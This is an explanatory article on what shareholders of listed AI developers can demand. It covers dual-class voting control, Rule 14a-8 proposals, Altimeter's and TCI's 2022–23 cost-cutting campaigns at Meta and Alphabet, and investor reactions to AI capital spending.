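# Activist Investors and Shareholder Proposals at Listed AI Developers

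## What shareholders of a listed AI developer can demand

Hedge funds and other profit-seeking investors ask developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for lower costs and higher returns, while pension funds, religious orders, unions and advocacy groups ask for oversight of what the AI does and the risks it brings. Until 2026, nearly all of this pressure fell on large technology companies for which AI was one business among several. Then two frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, came to the stock market. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 19 November. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history and was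 worth about $2 trillion.

What the new owners of those shares can actually make the company do is less than the word "owner" suggests.

### What a share carries

A share gives its holder a weak claim on the company's profits. Lenders, suppliers and staff are paid first, and the board of directors decides whether to pay out the remainder as dividends, use it to buy back shares or keep it in the business. A company can make money for years and pay its shareholders nothing, and courts rarely interfere.

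Most shares also carry votes. Shareholders elect the directors, usually every year, and vote on a few other matters, including mergers, changes to the company's charter, employee share plans and the choice of auditor. The board and the executives it appoints decide nearly everything else. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, sets out this division in its corporate statute, and its judges seldom second-guess business decisions that directors made in good faith. So a shareholder without the votes to replace the board cannot order a company to cancel a data centre, cut a tenth of its staff, hold back a model or publish a safety test.

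Shareholders can also act without winning a vote, by suing or by selling their shares. They can sue for their own losses or bring a "derivative" action, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. If enough shareholders sell, the share price drops, which matters to the board. AI developers pay staff partly in shares, so a lower price cuts the pay of engineers whom competitors would like to hire. A company that sells new shares to pay for chips and data centres must sell more of them to raise the same sum. Directors and executives usually own shares themselves. Where no shareholder controls the vote, a low price also attracts bidders and activist funds who think they could run the company better.

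### The annual meeting

Shareholders vote mostly at one meeting a year. A few weeks before it, the company sends them a proxy statement, which lists what they will vote on. Hardly any shareholders attend the meeting. Instead, they appoint a "proxy" to vote on their behalf, and they nearly always give their voting instructions online in advance.

Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a typical example, called a virtual meeting for 5 June and gave the vote to whoever held Class A or Class B shares at the close of business on 6 April, the "record date", so someone who first bought shares in May could not vote. According to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), the ballot covered the election of ten directors, the auditor, an extra 200 million shares for the employee share plan and executive pay. It also included a series of shareholder proposals, which are resolutions put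 forward by shareholders. Several dealt with board oversight of AI, misinformation made with AI and the use of data to train it. Others dealt with water use, immigration policy and "viewpoint diversity".

Those proposals reach the ballot through Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder proposal in its voting papers at its own expense. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted about 789 such proposals submitted across all US companies in the 2026 season, down from 951 the year before. Twenty concerned AI, up from 12 in 2024.

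Almost all shareholder proposals are advisory, or "precatory", meaning they ask the board to act but do not bind it. In a 2026 proposal, which the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) carries on its page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, shareholders "request" that the board take "all practicable steps in its control" towards one vote per share, and they leave the timetable to the board. Filers word proposals as requests because state law reserves the running of the business to the board, and a company may exclude a proposal that is improper under state law. A proposal that orders the directors to act is open to that objection.

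A binding resolution can cover only matters that shareholders have the power to decide. The usual example is amending the bylaws, the company's internal rules of procedure. Boards fear a contested director election more than any other binding vote. In this kind of proxy contest, a dissident shareholder nominates rival candidates and campaigns for them. Candidates who win join the board and vote on budgets, strategy and whether to keep the chief executive. In an ordinary uncontested election, shareholders can only withhold support, which embarrasses a director and at some companies forces the director to offer to resign.

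### Shares with unequal votes

At most companies in this field, shareholders' votes are not proportional to the money they invest, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Founders who want to raise money from the public without giving up control issue two or more classes of shares, keep the class with extra votes and sell the rest.

At Meta's annual meeting of 27 May 2026, for example, 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares took part, in person or by proxy (Meta, 2026). A Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. The Class B shares, held chiefly by the founder Mark Zuckerberg, therefore made up 16% of the shares at the meeting but carried 66% of the votes. If all the Class A holders had voted for a proposal and all the Class B holders against it, it would have failed with 34% of the votes in favour.

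By the same calculation, a proposal at that meeting that won 20% of all votes, none of them from Class B shares, would have had the support of about 59% of the Class A votes. People who follow these campaigns therefore focus on unaffiliated support rather than the overall result. Unaffiliated support is the share of votes in favour among shareholders other than the founders and insiders. The Class A percentage only approximates it, because insiders own some Class A shares too.

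A shareholder proposal to give all Meta shares equal votes cannot pass unless Zuckerberg votes for it, because he controls a majority of the votes. Even if it passed, it would not bind the company.

Like Meta, SpaceX has one-vote and ten-vote shares, but its Class B holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its listing. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Elon Musk and his fellow directors, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that this right would last as long as a single Class B share existed. The Council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a "sunset" clause to end the unequal votes within seven years of listing.

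It also objected to bylaws based on new Texas law. To submit a proposal, a SpaceX shareholder must hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and canvass holders of at least 67% of the voting power. At a company worth $2 trillion, a 3% stake costs about $60 billion. Shareholders also need 3% to sue directors on the company's behalf. Public pension officials from New York and California made a similar complaint in a letter, and added that the Texas code made proxy contests harder (Fortune, 2026).

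### Who the investors are

An activist fund is a hedge fund that buys a stake in a company to change how it is run and profit from the change. The stake is often only a few per cent, so the fund has to persuade other shareholders. It usually wants the company to cut costs, sell weak businesses or return more cash to shareholders, and it wants results within a few years.

Index funds hold every company in a market index in proportion to its size. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the largest, and they tend to have the most votes at a company without a controlling shareholder. They want the whole market to do well. Since they cannot sell their shares in a company they dislike, they influence it through votes and engagement, meaning private or joint talks with the company outside a vote. In February 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator,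 revised their guidance on which large holders may use the short disclosure form meant for passive investors. A fund that presses management too hard now risks losing access to that form, and Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors have changed how they engage as a result.

Pension funds invest for people who may retire in forty years, and sovereign funds, such as Norway's, invest a state's savings. Both want steady long-run returns and boards that answer to shareholders. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members together manage about $5.2 trillion, represents many of the American funds.

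Advocacy filers own shares partly to file proposals. On the left, many work through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and allied investors. In a letter to Meta's shareholders, ICCR (2026) backed a proposal for a report on whether Meta could tie executive pay to child safety. Its proponents held over $800 million of Meta stock, far less than 3% of the company. On the right, groups such as the National Legal and Policy Center file against what they see as political bias in business, and some also file on AI and data privacy. Zepralka and colleagues found that proposals opposing environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies made up about a fifth of all those voted on in 2026. None passed. The two camps can want similar things from an AI developer, such as disclosure of where its training data comes from, but they agree on little else.

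Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend how investors should vote. They make their money from client fees and have no stake in the outcome. Many of their clients own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot.

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, and they gain if the price falls. They do not seek votes, but they want the market to believe bad news about a company, which gives them a reason to look for it and sometimes to exaggerate it.

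Individual investors, the remaining group, vote less often than institutions do. They may matter more at newly listed AI developers than at other companies. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for them.

### The listed developers, and who controls them

As of December 2026 six large American AI developers have listed shares.

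- Alphabet, the parent of Google: yes, two people control the vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, hold 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.
- Microsoft: no one controls it. It has one class of common stock with one vote per share.
- Amazon: no one controls it. The founder, Jeff Bezos, has a large stake but nothing close to a majority.
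- Meta: yes. Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes, by the figure in the proposal that PRI carries.
- SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026: yes. Musk had 85% of the votes before the listing, as Fortune (2026) found in the prospectus.
- Anthropic: yes. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a company belonging to its co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

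Microsoft and Amazon are therefore the only companies on the list where a campaign can win a vote outright if the company's leaders oppose it. Both frontier labs that listed in 2026 are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts them from requirements such as having a majority of independent directors on the board.

OpenAI has filed for an IPO but has not listed, so for now its investors bargain with it privately and cannot use Rule 14a-8 to put proposals on its ballot. It announced in June 2026 that it had submitted IPO papers confidentially, which lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation then as $852 billion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) connected the delay with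 fears about AI safety, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

### Two demands on the same votes

Activist funds that want a company to spend less have to persuade the same shareholders as pension funds that want it to be safer. Index funds vote on both dissidents' board candidates and proposals for reports about AI risk, sometimes at the same meeting. Both camps also depend on the share price, which falls when investors think a company spends too much and can fall when they think it has taken a risk that will end in court.

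The demands of cost-focused investors and safety advocates don't always conflict. An investor who pushes for less spending on data centres may slow the training of larger models, which some safety advocates would welcome. But an investor who wants lower costs may also want to cut a safety team or months of testing before a release. It is unclear which of the two pressures would prevail at a frontier lab, where a delay can lose customers to a competitor and the founders or a trust hold the deciding votes.

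## How activist funds pressed Meta and Alphabet to cut costs

In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, an American technology investor, published a letter telling Meta to spend less. TCI Fund Management, a London hedge fund, made the same demand of Alphabet in a public letter that November and wrote again in January 2023. Each company announced the largest layoffs in its history within ten weeks of receiving its first letter. But both had begun cutting costs before the letters came, and neither investor could have forced them to act because founders controlled the votes at both companies.

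### The steps of a campaign

An activist fund starts by buying shares quietly, because the price tends to rise once other investors learn that an activist is involved. Under US securities law, an investor who passes 5% of a class of voting shares must file a Schedule 13D with the SEC. The investor must disclose their identity, holdings, recent trades, source of funds and any plans to change the board, sell parts of the business or merge it. In 2022 investors had ten days to file. Since February 2024 they have had five business days, which leaves less time to keep buying before other investors find out. Funds that agree to act together count as one holder, so three such funds with 2% each must file. Index funds and other passive investors can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead.

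The fund then approaches the company privately, usually with an analysis of its spending and a request for a meeting. Some campaigns end there, and outsiders never hear of them. If the talks stall, the fund publishes a letter or a slide deck. It addresses the letter to the chief executive or the board but also writes it for other shareholders.

A letter puts pressure on a company because the fund can follow it by nominating rival directors. Company bylaws typically allow nominations only during a window of about a month, which closes about three months before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. Since 2022, both sides' candidates have had to appear on the same voting card. Shareholders can therefore replace one or two weak directors without giving the fund control of the board, which makes it easier for a fund to win at least one seat. The fund pays for its own campaign and must solicit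 holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

Most of these fights end in a settlement before the vote. The company appoints one or two directors acceptable to the fund, and may also announce a cost review or a share buyback. The fund signs a "standstill", a promise not to campaign against the board or raise its stake above a set level for about a year.

TCI had previously proposed its own directors at Canadian National Railway, which named a new chief executive in 2022 after its fight with the fund, according to BNN Bloomberg.

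### What is left when founders hold the votes

An activist fund can buy shares in Meta or Alphabet, ask for a meeting and publish a letter, but it cannot credibly threaten to replace directors because the founders would outvote it. Without that threat, the board has little reason to settle with the fund.

The companies' size is a further obstacle, and neither TCI nor Altimeter came near the 5% threshold for filing a Schedule 13D. Alphabet had about 5.96 billion Class A shares at the end of 2022, and they traded near $96 just before TCI's first letter. Buying 5% of them would have cost nearly $30 billion and carried about 2% of the votes. TCI said it held more than $6 billion of Alphabet stock, roughly 0.5% of the company. Altimeter owned 2.5 million Meta shares, according to *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022). That stake was worth a little over $300 million and amounted to less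 than 0.1% of Meta.

Even approaching the company privately may achieve little. Before Alphabet's 2023 annual meeting, the British pension investor Railpen (2023) announced that it would vote against two long-standing directors, including the chair. It complained that unequal voting rights "insulate management from shareholder concerns" and thought they helped explain how Alphabet dealt with its shareholders. It also said that other investors had similar trouble engaging with the company. Railpen could express its objection by voting against the directors, but its votes could not remove them.

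Both campaigns consisted of public letters with no threat behind them. Altimeter wrote "We don't have any demands" in its letter, as quoted in Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*, and asked only "to further engage".

### Altimeter's letter to Meta

Brad Gerstner, Altimeter's founder and chief executive, published his letter on 24 October 2022, when Meta's shares had lost more than 60% of their value since the start of the year. He argued that the company had "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency", and that investors had lost confidence in it when it renamed itself after the metaverse, the virtual world that Zuckerberg wanted to build. Meta's share price had fallen from 23 times its yearly earnings to 12 times, less than half the average for its peers, according to the letter's figures in The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor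 To Meta*.

He made three requests and put a sum on each:

- Meta should cut what it spent on staff by at least 20%, saving $10 billion a year. Gerstner said that this would merely return staff costs to their level of mid-2021.
- It should cut yearly capital spending by at least $5 billion, from $30 billion to $25 billion.
- It should hold metaverse investment to $5 billion a year, which would save another $5 billion.

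Together the savings came to $20 billion and would double free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, to $40 billion a year. A company can use this cash for buybacks, dividends or new ventures.

Gerstner praised Meta's AI work, said that AI could improve every Meta product, and wanted the company to maintain its investment in AI. But he also asked it to cut capital spending by $5 billion. Two days later, Meta published its forecast for 2023 and attributed "substantially all" of the growth in capital spending to AI capacity. Meta would have found it hard to cut $5 billion without building some of that capacity more cheaply or more slowly.

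### TCI's letters to Alphabet

TCI had owned Alphabet shares since 2017. Its founder, Christopher Hohn, usually campaigns for higher returns, but in 2021 he launched a campaign to make dozens of large companies, including Alphabet, put their plans for cutting carbon emissions to a shareholder vote (Fox Business, *Activist investor TCI calls on Google parent Alphabet to slash costs*). In his letter of 15 November 2022, he pressed Alphabet to cut costs.

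TCI's letter began with Alphabet's headcount, which had grown by 20% a year since 2017 and more than doubled, to 186,779. TCI also thought each employee too expensive, and cited an S&P Global analysis in which pay at Alphabet was 153% higher than at the 20 largest listed technology companies in the United States, according to Silicon Republic's *Activist investor urges Alphabet to cut headcount and costs* (2022). That comparison probably overstates the waste, since a company full of software engineers will pay more per head than one that runs factories or warehouses. The letter had stronger evidence in Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2022, when expenses rose by 18% and revenue by 6%, according to Sharecast's *Activist investor TCI Fund Management calls on Alphabet to cut costs* (2022).

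TCI also wanted Alphabet to at least halve the annual losses at Other Bets, the part of the company that holds its long-shot ventures. Other Bets had brought in $3 billion and lost $20 billion over five years, and TCI estimated that it was now losing $6 billion a year. TCI singled out Waymo, the self-driving car company, saying it "has not justified its excessive investment". Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned their own self-driving venture the month before.

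TCI also asked Alphabet to publish a target profit margin for Google Services, the segment that includes search, YouTube and Android. The segment's margin before interest and tax was 39% in 2021, and TCI thought that at least 40% was "easily achievable". Alphabet had $116 billion in cash and was buying back about $60 billion of shares a year. SiliconANGLE's *Activist investor TCI urges Alphabet to reduce costs* (2022) reported that TCI told Alphabet to buy back more until it became "cash neutral" like Apple, meaning that it would hold about as much cash as debt.

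On 20 January 2023 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced about 12,000 job cuts, 6% of the workforce. Hohn wrote to him the same day, saying this was too few. He pointed out that Alphabet had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, and asked it to cut a fifth of its staff, to about 150,000. He also wanted lower pay, with less of it in shares, arguing that competition for technology workers had eased. He noted that the median salary in 2021 had been nearly $300,000. *Rishi Sunak’s old hedge fund boss ... wants Alphabet to lay off more staff and slash pay* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the letter at length.

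### What the companies had done by the end of 2023

The table compares the requests with the outcomes. Most of the figures come from the annual results that Meta (2024) and Alphabet (2024) published early the next year. The 2023 figures for Google Services and Other Bets come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*.

| Request | Before | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: cut staff costs by 20% | 86,482 staff at end of 2022 | 67,317 staff, down 22% |
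| Meta: capital spending of $25bn | $32.0bn in 2022 | $28.1bn |
| Meta: at most $5bn a year on the metaverse | $13.7bn loss in 2022 | $16.1bn loss |
| Meta: free cash flow of $40bn | $18.4bn in 2022 | $43.0bn |
| Alphabet: about 150,000 staff | 190,234 at end of 2022 | 182,502, down 4% |
| Alphabet: Google Services margin of 40% | 39% in 2021 | 35% |
| Alphabet: halve the Other Bets loss | $6bn a year (TCI's estimate) | $4.1bn |
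| Alphabet: buy back more shares | $59.3bn in 2022 | $61.5bn |
| Alphabet: limit pay in shares | $19.4bn in 2022 | $22.5bn |

Meta did much of what Altimeter wanted. Zuckerberg laid off more than 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced about 10,000 further cuts the following March. The 22% fall in headcount covers both rounds, because the count at the end of 2022 still included most of the people laid off in November. In February 2023, Zuckerberg called the year ahead the "Year of Efficiency". In the same announcement, Meta (2023) lowered its forecast of total expenses for the year from $94–100 billion to $89–95 billion, and its forecast of capital spending from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. It had cancelled several data centre projects and moved to a cheaper design. Actual spending was below both new ranges.

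Meta's free cash flow reached $43 billion within a year, passing Gerstner's $40 billion target, mainly because advertising recovered. He had expected the whole $20 billion increase to come from savings. Instead, Meta's total costs rose by 1% and its revenue rose by $18.3 billion. Capital spending fell by about $4 billion, which accounts for a sixth of the improvement in free cash flow. The cuts still mattered, because Meta spent at least $6 billion less in 2023 than it had planned before February. Without them, higher costs would have absorbed much of the new revenue.

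Zuckerberg did the opposite of what Altimeter asked on the metaverse. Reality Labs, the division responsible for it, lost over three times the proposed cap, and Meta told investors to expect an even larger loss in 2024.

Meta's cost cutting did not lead to larger buybacks. The company spent $44.5 billion on its own shares in 2021, $27.9 billion in 2022 and $20.0 billion in 2023. The board authorised another $40 billion and then $50 billion in buybacks, but an authorisation does not oblige a company to buy. Meta did declare its first dividend in February 2024.

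Alphabet conceded much less to TCI. At the end of 2023 it employed about 32,500 more people than Hohn had asked for. Its stock-based compensation rose 16% that year, while buybacks rose 4%, and it still held $111 billion in cash and securities. Its overall operating margin rose from 26% to 27%. Two unusual items offset each other in the 2023 figure: $3.9 billion of charges for severance and empty offices, and a $3.9 billion reduction in depreciation because Alphabet had raised its estimate of how long its servers would last from four years to six.

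Part of the fall in Other Bets' loss from the $6 billion TCI cited reflects an accounting change, because Alphabet moved its AI laboratory DeepMind out of that segment at the start of 2023. By 2025 the segment's loss had grown to $7.5 billion. The Google Services margin passed 40% that year, about three years after TCI called that target easy.

### Whether the letters caused the cuts

Altimeter cannot have started the retrenchment at Meta, which began months before the fund's letter. In February 2022 the shares fell 22% in a few hours when heavy metaverse spending cut into profits (Ortutay, 2022, *Shares of Facebook parent Meta plunge 22% on lower profits*). In May Meta slowed or stopped hiring for most mid-level and senior jobs. In July it reported its first ever fall in quarterly revenue, and Zuckerberg spoke of plans to "steadily reduce headcount growth", according to Silicon Republic.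 On 29 September, 25 days before the letter, he told staff that Meta would freeze hiring and cut most teams' budgets, even those of growing teams, according to an attendee cited in Wagner (2022), *Meta tells employees it will freeze hiring and restructure some teams*. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg announces Meta hiring freeze, expects headcount to be lower in 2023* (2022) reported that he already expected the company to be smaller in 2023. When Gerstner published the letter, the press was already reporting that Meta was considering layoffs that might affect 15% of its staff.

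Altimeter might still have made the cuts deeper or quicker. The sixteen days between its letter and the layoffs offer the most evidence on this. On 26 October, two days after the letter, Meta forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, more than in 2022, and said that losses at Reality Labs would grow "significantly". *Investors punish Zuckerberg as costly metaverse pitch falls flat* (Mehta and Paul, 2022) reported that the shares fell 20% after hours, taking $67 billion off Meta's value. The Spokesman-Review quoted the analyst Brent Thill, who complained on the call with executives of "too many experimental bets versus proven bets in the core". On 9 November, Zuckerberg announced the layoffs and promised lower costs than Meta had "outlined to investors recently".

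Meta's October forecast came two days after Gerstner's letter and made no concession to it. Meta changed its plans after its share price fell. Two days is too short to rework a budget, so the forecast does not prove that Zuckerberg ignored Gerstner. But if only one of the two events influenced him, it was more likely the fall in the share price. That could affect him without a shareholder vote, and it reduced the value of the shares Meta used to pay its staff, which came to some $12 billion in 2022.

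Zuckerberg gave other reasons in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (Zuckerberg, 2022). He wrote that he had expected the pandemic's surge in online commerce to last, and he blamed a weaker economy, more competition and "ads signal loss" for revenue far below his hopes. Signal loss followed Apple's decision in 2021 to require apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta lost data that it had used to aim advertisements and measure their results. A chief executive has every reason to leave a critical shareholder out of such an account, but the causes he named were real. Silicon UK's *Meta Pleases As 'Year Of Efficiency' Pays Off With FY23 Results* later attributed the poor profits of 2022 to similar causes and to metaverse spending.

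The dates are less conclusive at Alphabet. In September 2022 Pichai said he hoped to make the company 20% "more efficient", which Data Center Dynamics interpreted as cutting bureaucracy more than staff. In late October Alphabet said it would cut hiring by more than half, as advertisers were spending less, according to The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022). But slowing hiring is a much smaller step than layoffs, and the layoffs came 66 days after TCI's letter. Fortune (2023) described them as following investor pressure to curb spending.

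Alphabet's shares rose more than 4% on the day of TCI's letter, adding some $50 billion to the company's value, a signal that Altimeter lacked. Part of the rise may have reflected gains in technology shares generally. Even so, Pichai and his board could see that the market liked the idea of a leaner Alphabet, and a letter that names a figure gives analysts something to ask about on the next earnings call. The best case for the letters is that they turned a general dislike of spending into specific numbers and made it awkward for managers to cut less than their competitors.

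Layoffs at other companies also weaken the case that activists caused the cuts. Amazon and Microsoft cut thousands of jobs the same winter without receiving a comparable public letter. Stripe, a payments company with no listed shares for an activist to buy, cut 14% of its staff, slightly more than the 13% Meta cut in November. TCI cited these layoffs as an argument in its own letter, so they had begun without its pressure. Alphabet also cut a far smaller share of its workforce than Meta, even though TCI's stake was worth about twenty times Altimeter's and TCI named a headcount and wrote twice. Meta's shares had fallen much further than Alphabet's, which were down 34% for the year. A comparison of two companies is only suggestive, but it fits the view that falling share prices influenced the cuts more than the letters did.

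Layoffs are weak evidence of the funds' influence, because any advertising company whose costs were growing faster than its revenue was likely to cut staff in 2022. Requests that the slump alone would not have produced are a better test. Altimeter wanted Meta to cap metaverse spending at $5 billion. TCI wanted Alphabet to reduce its workforce to 150,000, and it went further than most in pressing for a sharp retreat from Waymo. The companies turned down all three requests. Meta's capital spending is a partial exception, since Zuckerberg went from forecasting an increase to making a cut. His message of 9 November mentioned a "thorough review" of infrastructure spending, and Altimeter's Gerstner may have helped people inside Meta who wanted one, though no public record shows whether he did. Meta's capital spending began to climb again in 2024.

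The letters probably affected the timing and scale of decisions managers were already inclined to make. There is little sign that the letters changed a founder's mind about a project he valued.

### Cuts to ethics and responsible-AI teams

Technology companies also shrank or dissolved several teams that studied the harms of their products during these months. The documented cases mostly suggest causes other than investor pressure to cut costs.

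In September 2022, more than six weeks before Altimeter's letter, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation Team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. Wired reported that in November 2022, days after Elon Musk took Twitter private, the company dismissed nearly all of the group that studied bias in its algorithms. Musk wanted those cuts, but he did not need an activist campaign to get them because he owned the company outright.

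The fullest account concerns Microsoft, which laid off its entire ethics and society team, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023. The team's job was to turn the company's AI principles into product design. It had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already cut it to about seven. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, a Microsoft vice-president explained to the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said that its overall investment in the field was increasing. No activist fund was campaigning publicly at Microsoft at the time, and the pressure described in the recording was to ship ahead of competitors.

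Neither Altimeter nor TCI asked for cuts to ethics or safety staff, and no other investor is on record as doing so in 2022 or 2023. Their demands may still have affected those staff indirectly. When a fund asks a company to cut a fifth of its payroll, managers choose who goes, and a team that earns no revenue and sometimes delays launches has few defenders. In his message about the November 2022 layoffs, Zuckerberg named recruiting and the business teams as the hardest hit and did not mention ethics staff. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of the team's members kept their jobs and moved to the group building generative AI products.

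## Investor demands over AI capital spending

In 2022 Altimeter asked Meta to hold its capital spending to $25 billion a year. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, and no activist fund appears to have campaigned publicly to stop it. Zuckerberg's control of the votes partly explains this, but Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder and are spending even more. Many profit-seeking investors don't want these companies to spend less on AI, because they expect the spending to be profitable.

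### Why an investor might want more spending

When a company buys chips or builds a data centre, it spends the cash straight away but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, through depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads an asset's price over the years it is used. Alphabet generally depreciates servers over six years. If it buys $60 billion of them, its free cash flow falls by $60 billion, while its profit falls by $10 billion a year for six years.

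Whether shareholders should welcome the purchase depends on what the servers earn. Two investors could agree on every figure in Alphabet's accounts and still disagree about the purchase because they expect different earnings. If both want a return of 10% a year, the servers must bring in about $13.8 billion a year, after electricity and other running costs, to justify their price. An investor who expects $20 billion a year would value the servers at $87 billion and should want Alphabet to buy more, while one who expects $8 billion would value them at $35 billion and should ask it to stop.

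Early in a building boom, investors can learn little from company accounts about whether AI spending is profitable. According to the annual report that Alphabet (2026) published in February, its capital spending nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but depreciation rose by only 77%, to $21.1 billion, and operating profit rose by half. Most of the cost of the newest data centres had not yet been deducted from profit. Reported profits can also include gains on investments in other AI companies, which don't show whether a company's own data centres are profitable. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its stake in Anthropic.

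Some AI spending is meant to protect existing businesses. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* raises the possibility that language models will displace Google's search business entirely. An investor who takes that risk seriously will compare the return on Alphabet's AI spending with the profits the company would earn without it, which might be much lower than today's. Meta's spending is harder to defend on these grounds. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to outside customers, while Meta uses nearly all of its own and has to earn the money back through advertising and new products. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, Zuckerberg said that a cloud service was "definitely on the table", according to Barchart (2026).

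Investors who want cash now are already getting less of it through share buybacks. Meta bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025 or the first of 2026, and its finance chief, Susan Li, said AI investment was the company's highest priority for its capital. Alphabet cut its buybacks from $62.2 billion in 2024 to $45.7 billion in 2025, while its long-term debt quadrupled to $46.5 billion.

### What the four companies have spent

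The table gives capital spending by calendar year in billions of dollars. The last column shows the companies' forecasts as of October 2026.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 28 | about 41 | about 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Amazon | about 64 | about 53 | 83 | 135 | 220 |
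| Total | about 156 | about 154 | about 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts. Meta's earlier figures come from its annual results, the latest published in January (Meta, 2026). Alphabet's come from its annual report, except the 2022 figure, which is from the data site TickerLeague. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures for 2022 to 2024 are estimates worked back from the calendar-year growth rates in the Platformonomics retrospective. Amazon's 2022 figure is from its own accounts, and its 2023 figure is calculated from the 2024 total and growth rate in Platformonomics (2025).

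Capital spending figures are only roughly comparable between companies. As Epoch AI explains, Microsoft counts the full value of a new finance lease, which works much like buying equipment on credit, while Meta counts only the repayments. Amazon's total also covers warehouses and delivery vehicles, though its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, accounted for 72% of the 2025 figure.

Meta's spending dipped in 2023 but then rose again, and is now on course for more than five times the limit Altimeter proposed. The case for the limit had also weakened, because by 2025 Meta's revenue was growing by 22% a year. Altimeter itself invested in OpenAI, one of the world's largest users of computing power, in October 2024.

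The AI spending boom has used up most of the cash that activists once asked companies to return to shareholders. Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, though Alphabet's outflow of $9.1 billion also reflected a European fine and an inventory of chips it planned to sell. Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend substantially more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely that year, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for the large cloud companies.

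Companies that pay for data centres out of their own cash can ignore investors who disapprove, but those that need outside money have to persuade someone to provide it. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities in October 2026 but was creating a new class of shares that could raise more. The new shares will carry no votes, so Zuckerberg will keep control. Investors could still refuse to buy them, or charge Meta more to borrow. This may be a stronger check on a founder than any shareholder proposal, but it works only if most investors are doubtful, because a company needs only enough willing buyers to raise the money.

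### How share prices have reacted

Microsoft and Meta both reported results on the evening of 28 January 2026. Microsoft disclosed capital spending of $37.5 billion for the quarter, and its shares fell about 10% the next day, erasing roughly $357 billion of market value. Meta forecast spending of $115–135 billion for the year, up from $72 billion in 2025, and its shares jumped more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Parameter (2026). These opposite reactions suggest that investors were not simply objecting to AI spending. Meta's quarterly revenue had grown by 24% and its forecast for the next quarter was strong, while Microsoft's investors worried that growth at Azure, its cloud business, was slowing.

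The October 2026 results fit the same pattern. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, and that the company lost $500 billion in value. Yet Alphabet had left its spending forecast for the year unchanged, and its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Search revenue, however, grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected. Investors seem to have worried less about the amount of spending than about the search business that was supposed to fund it.

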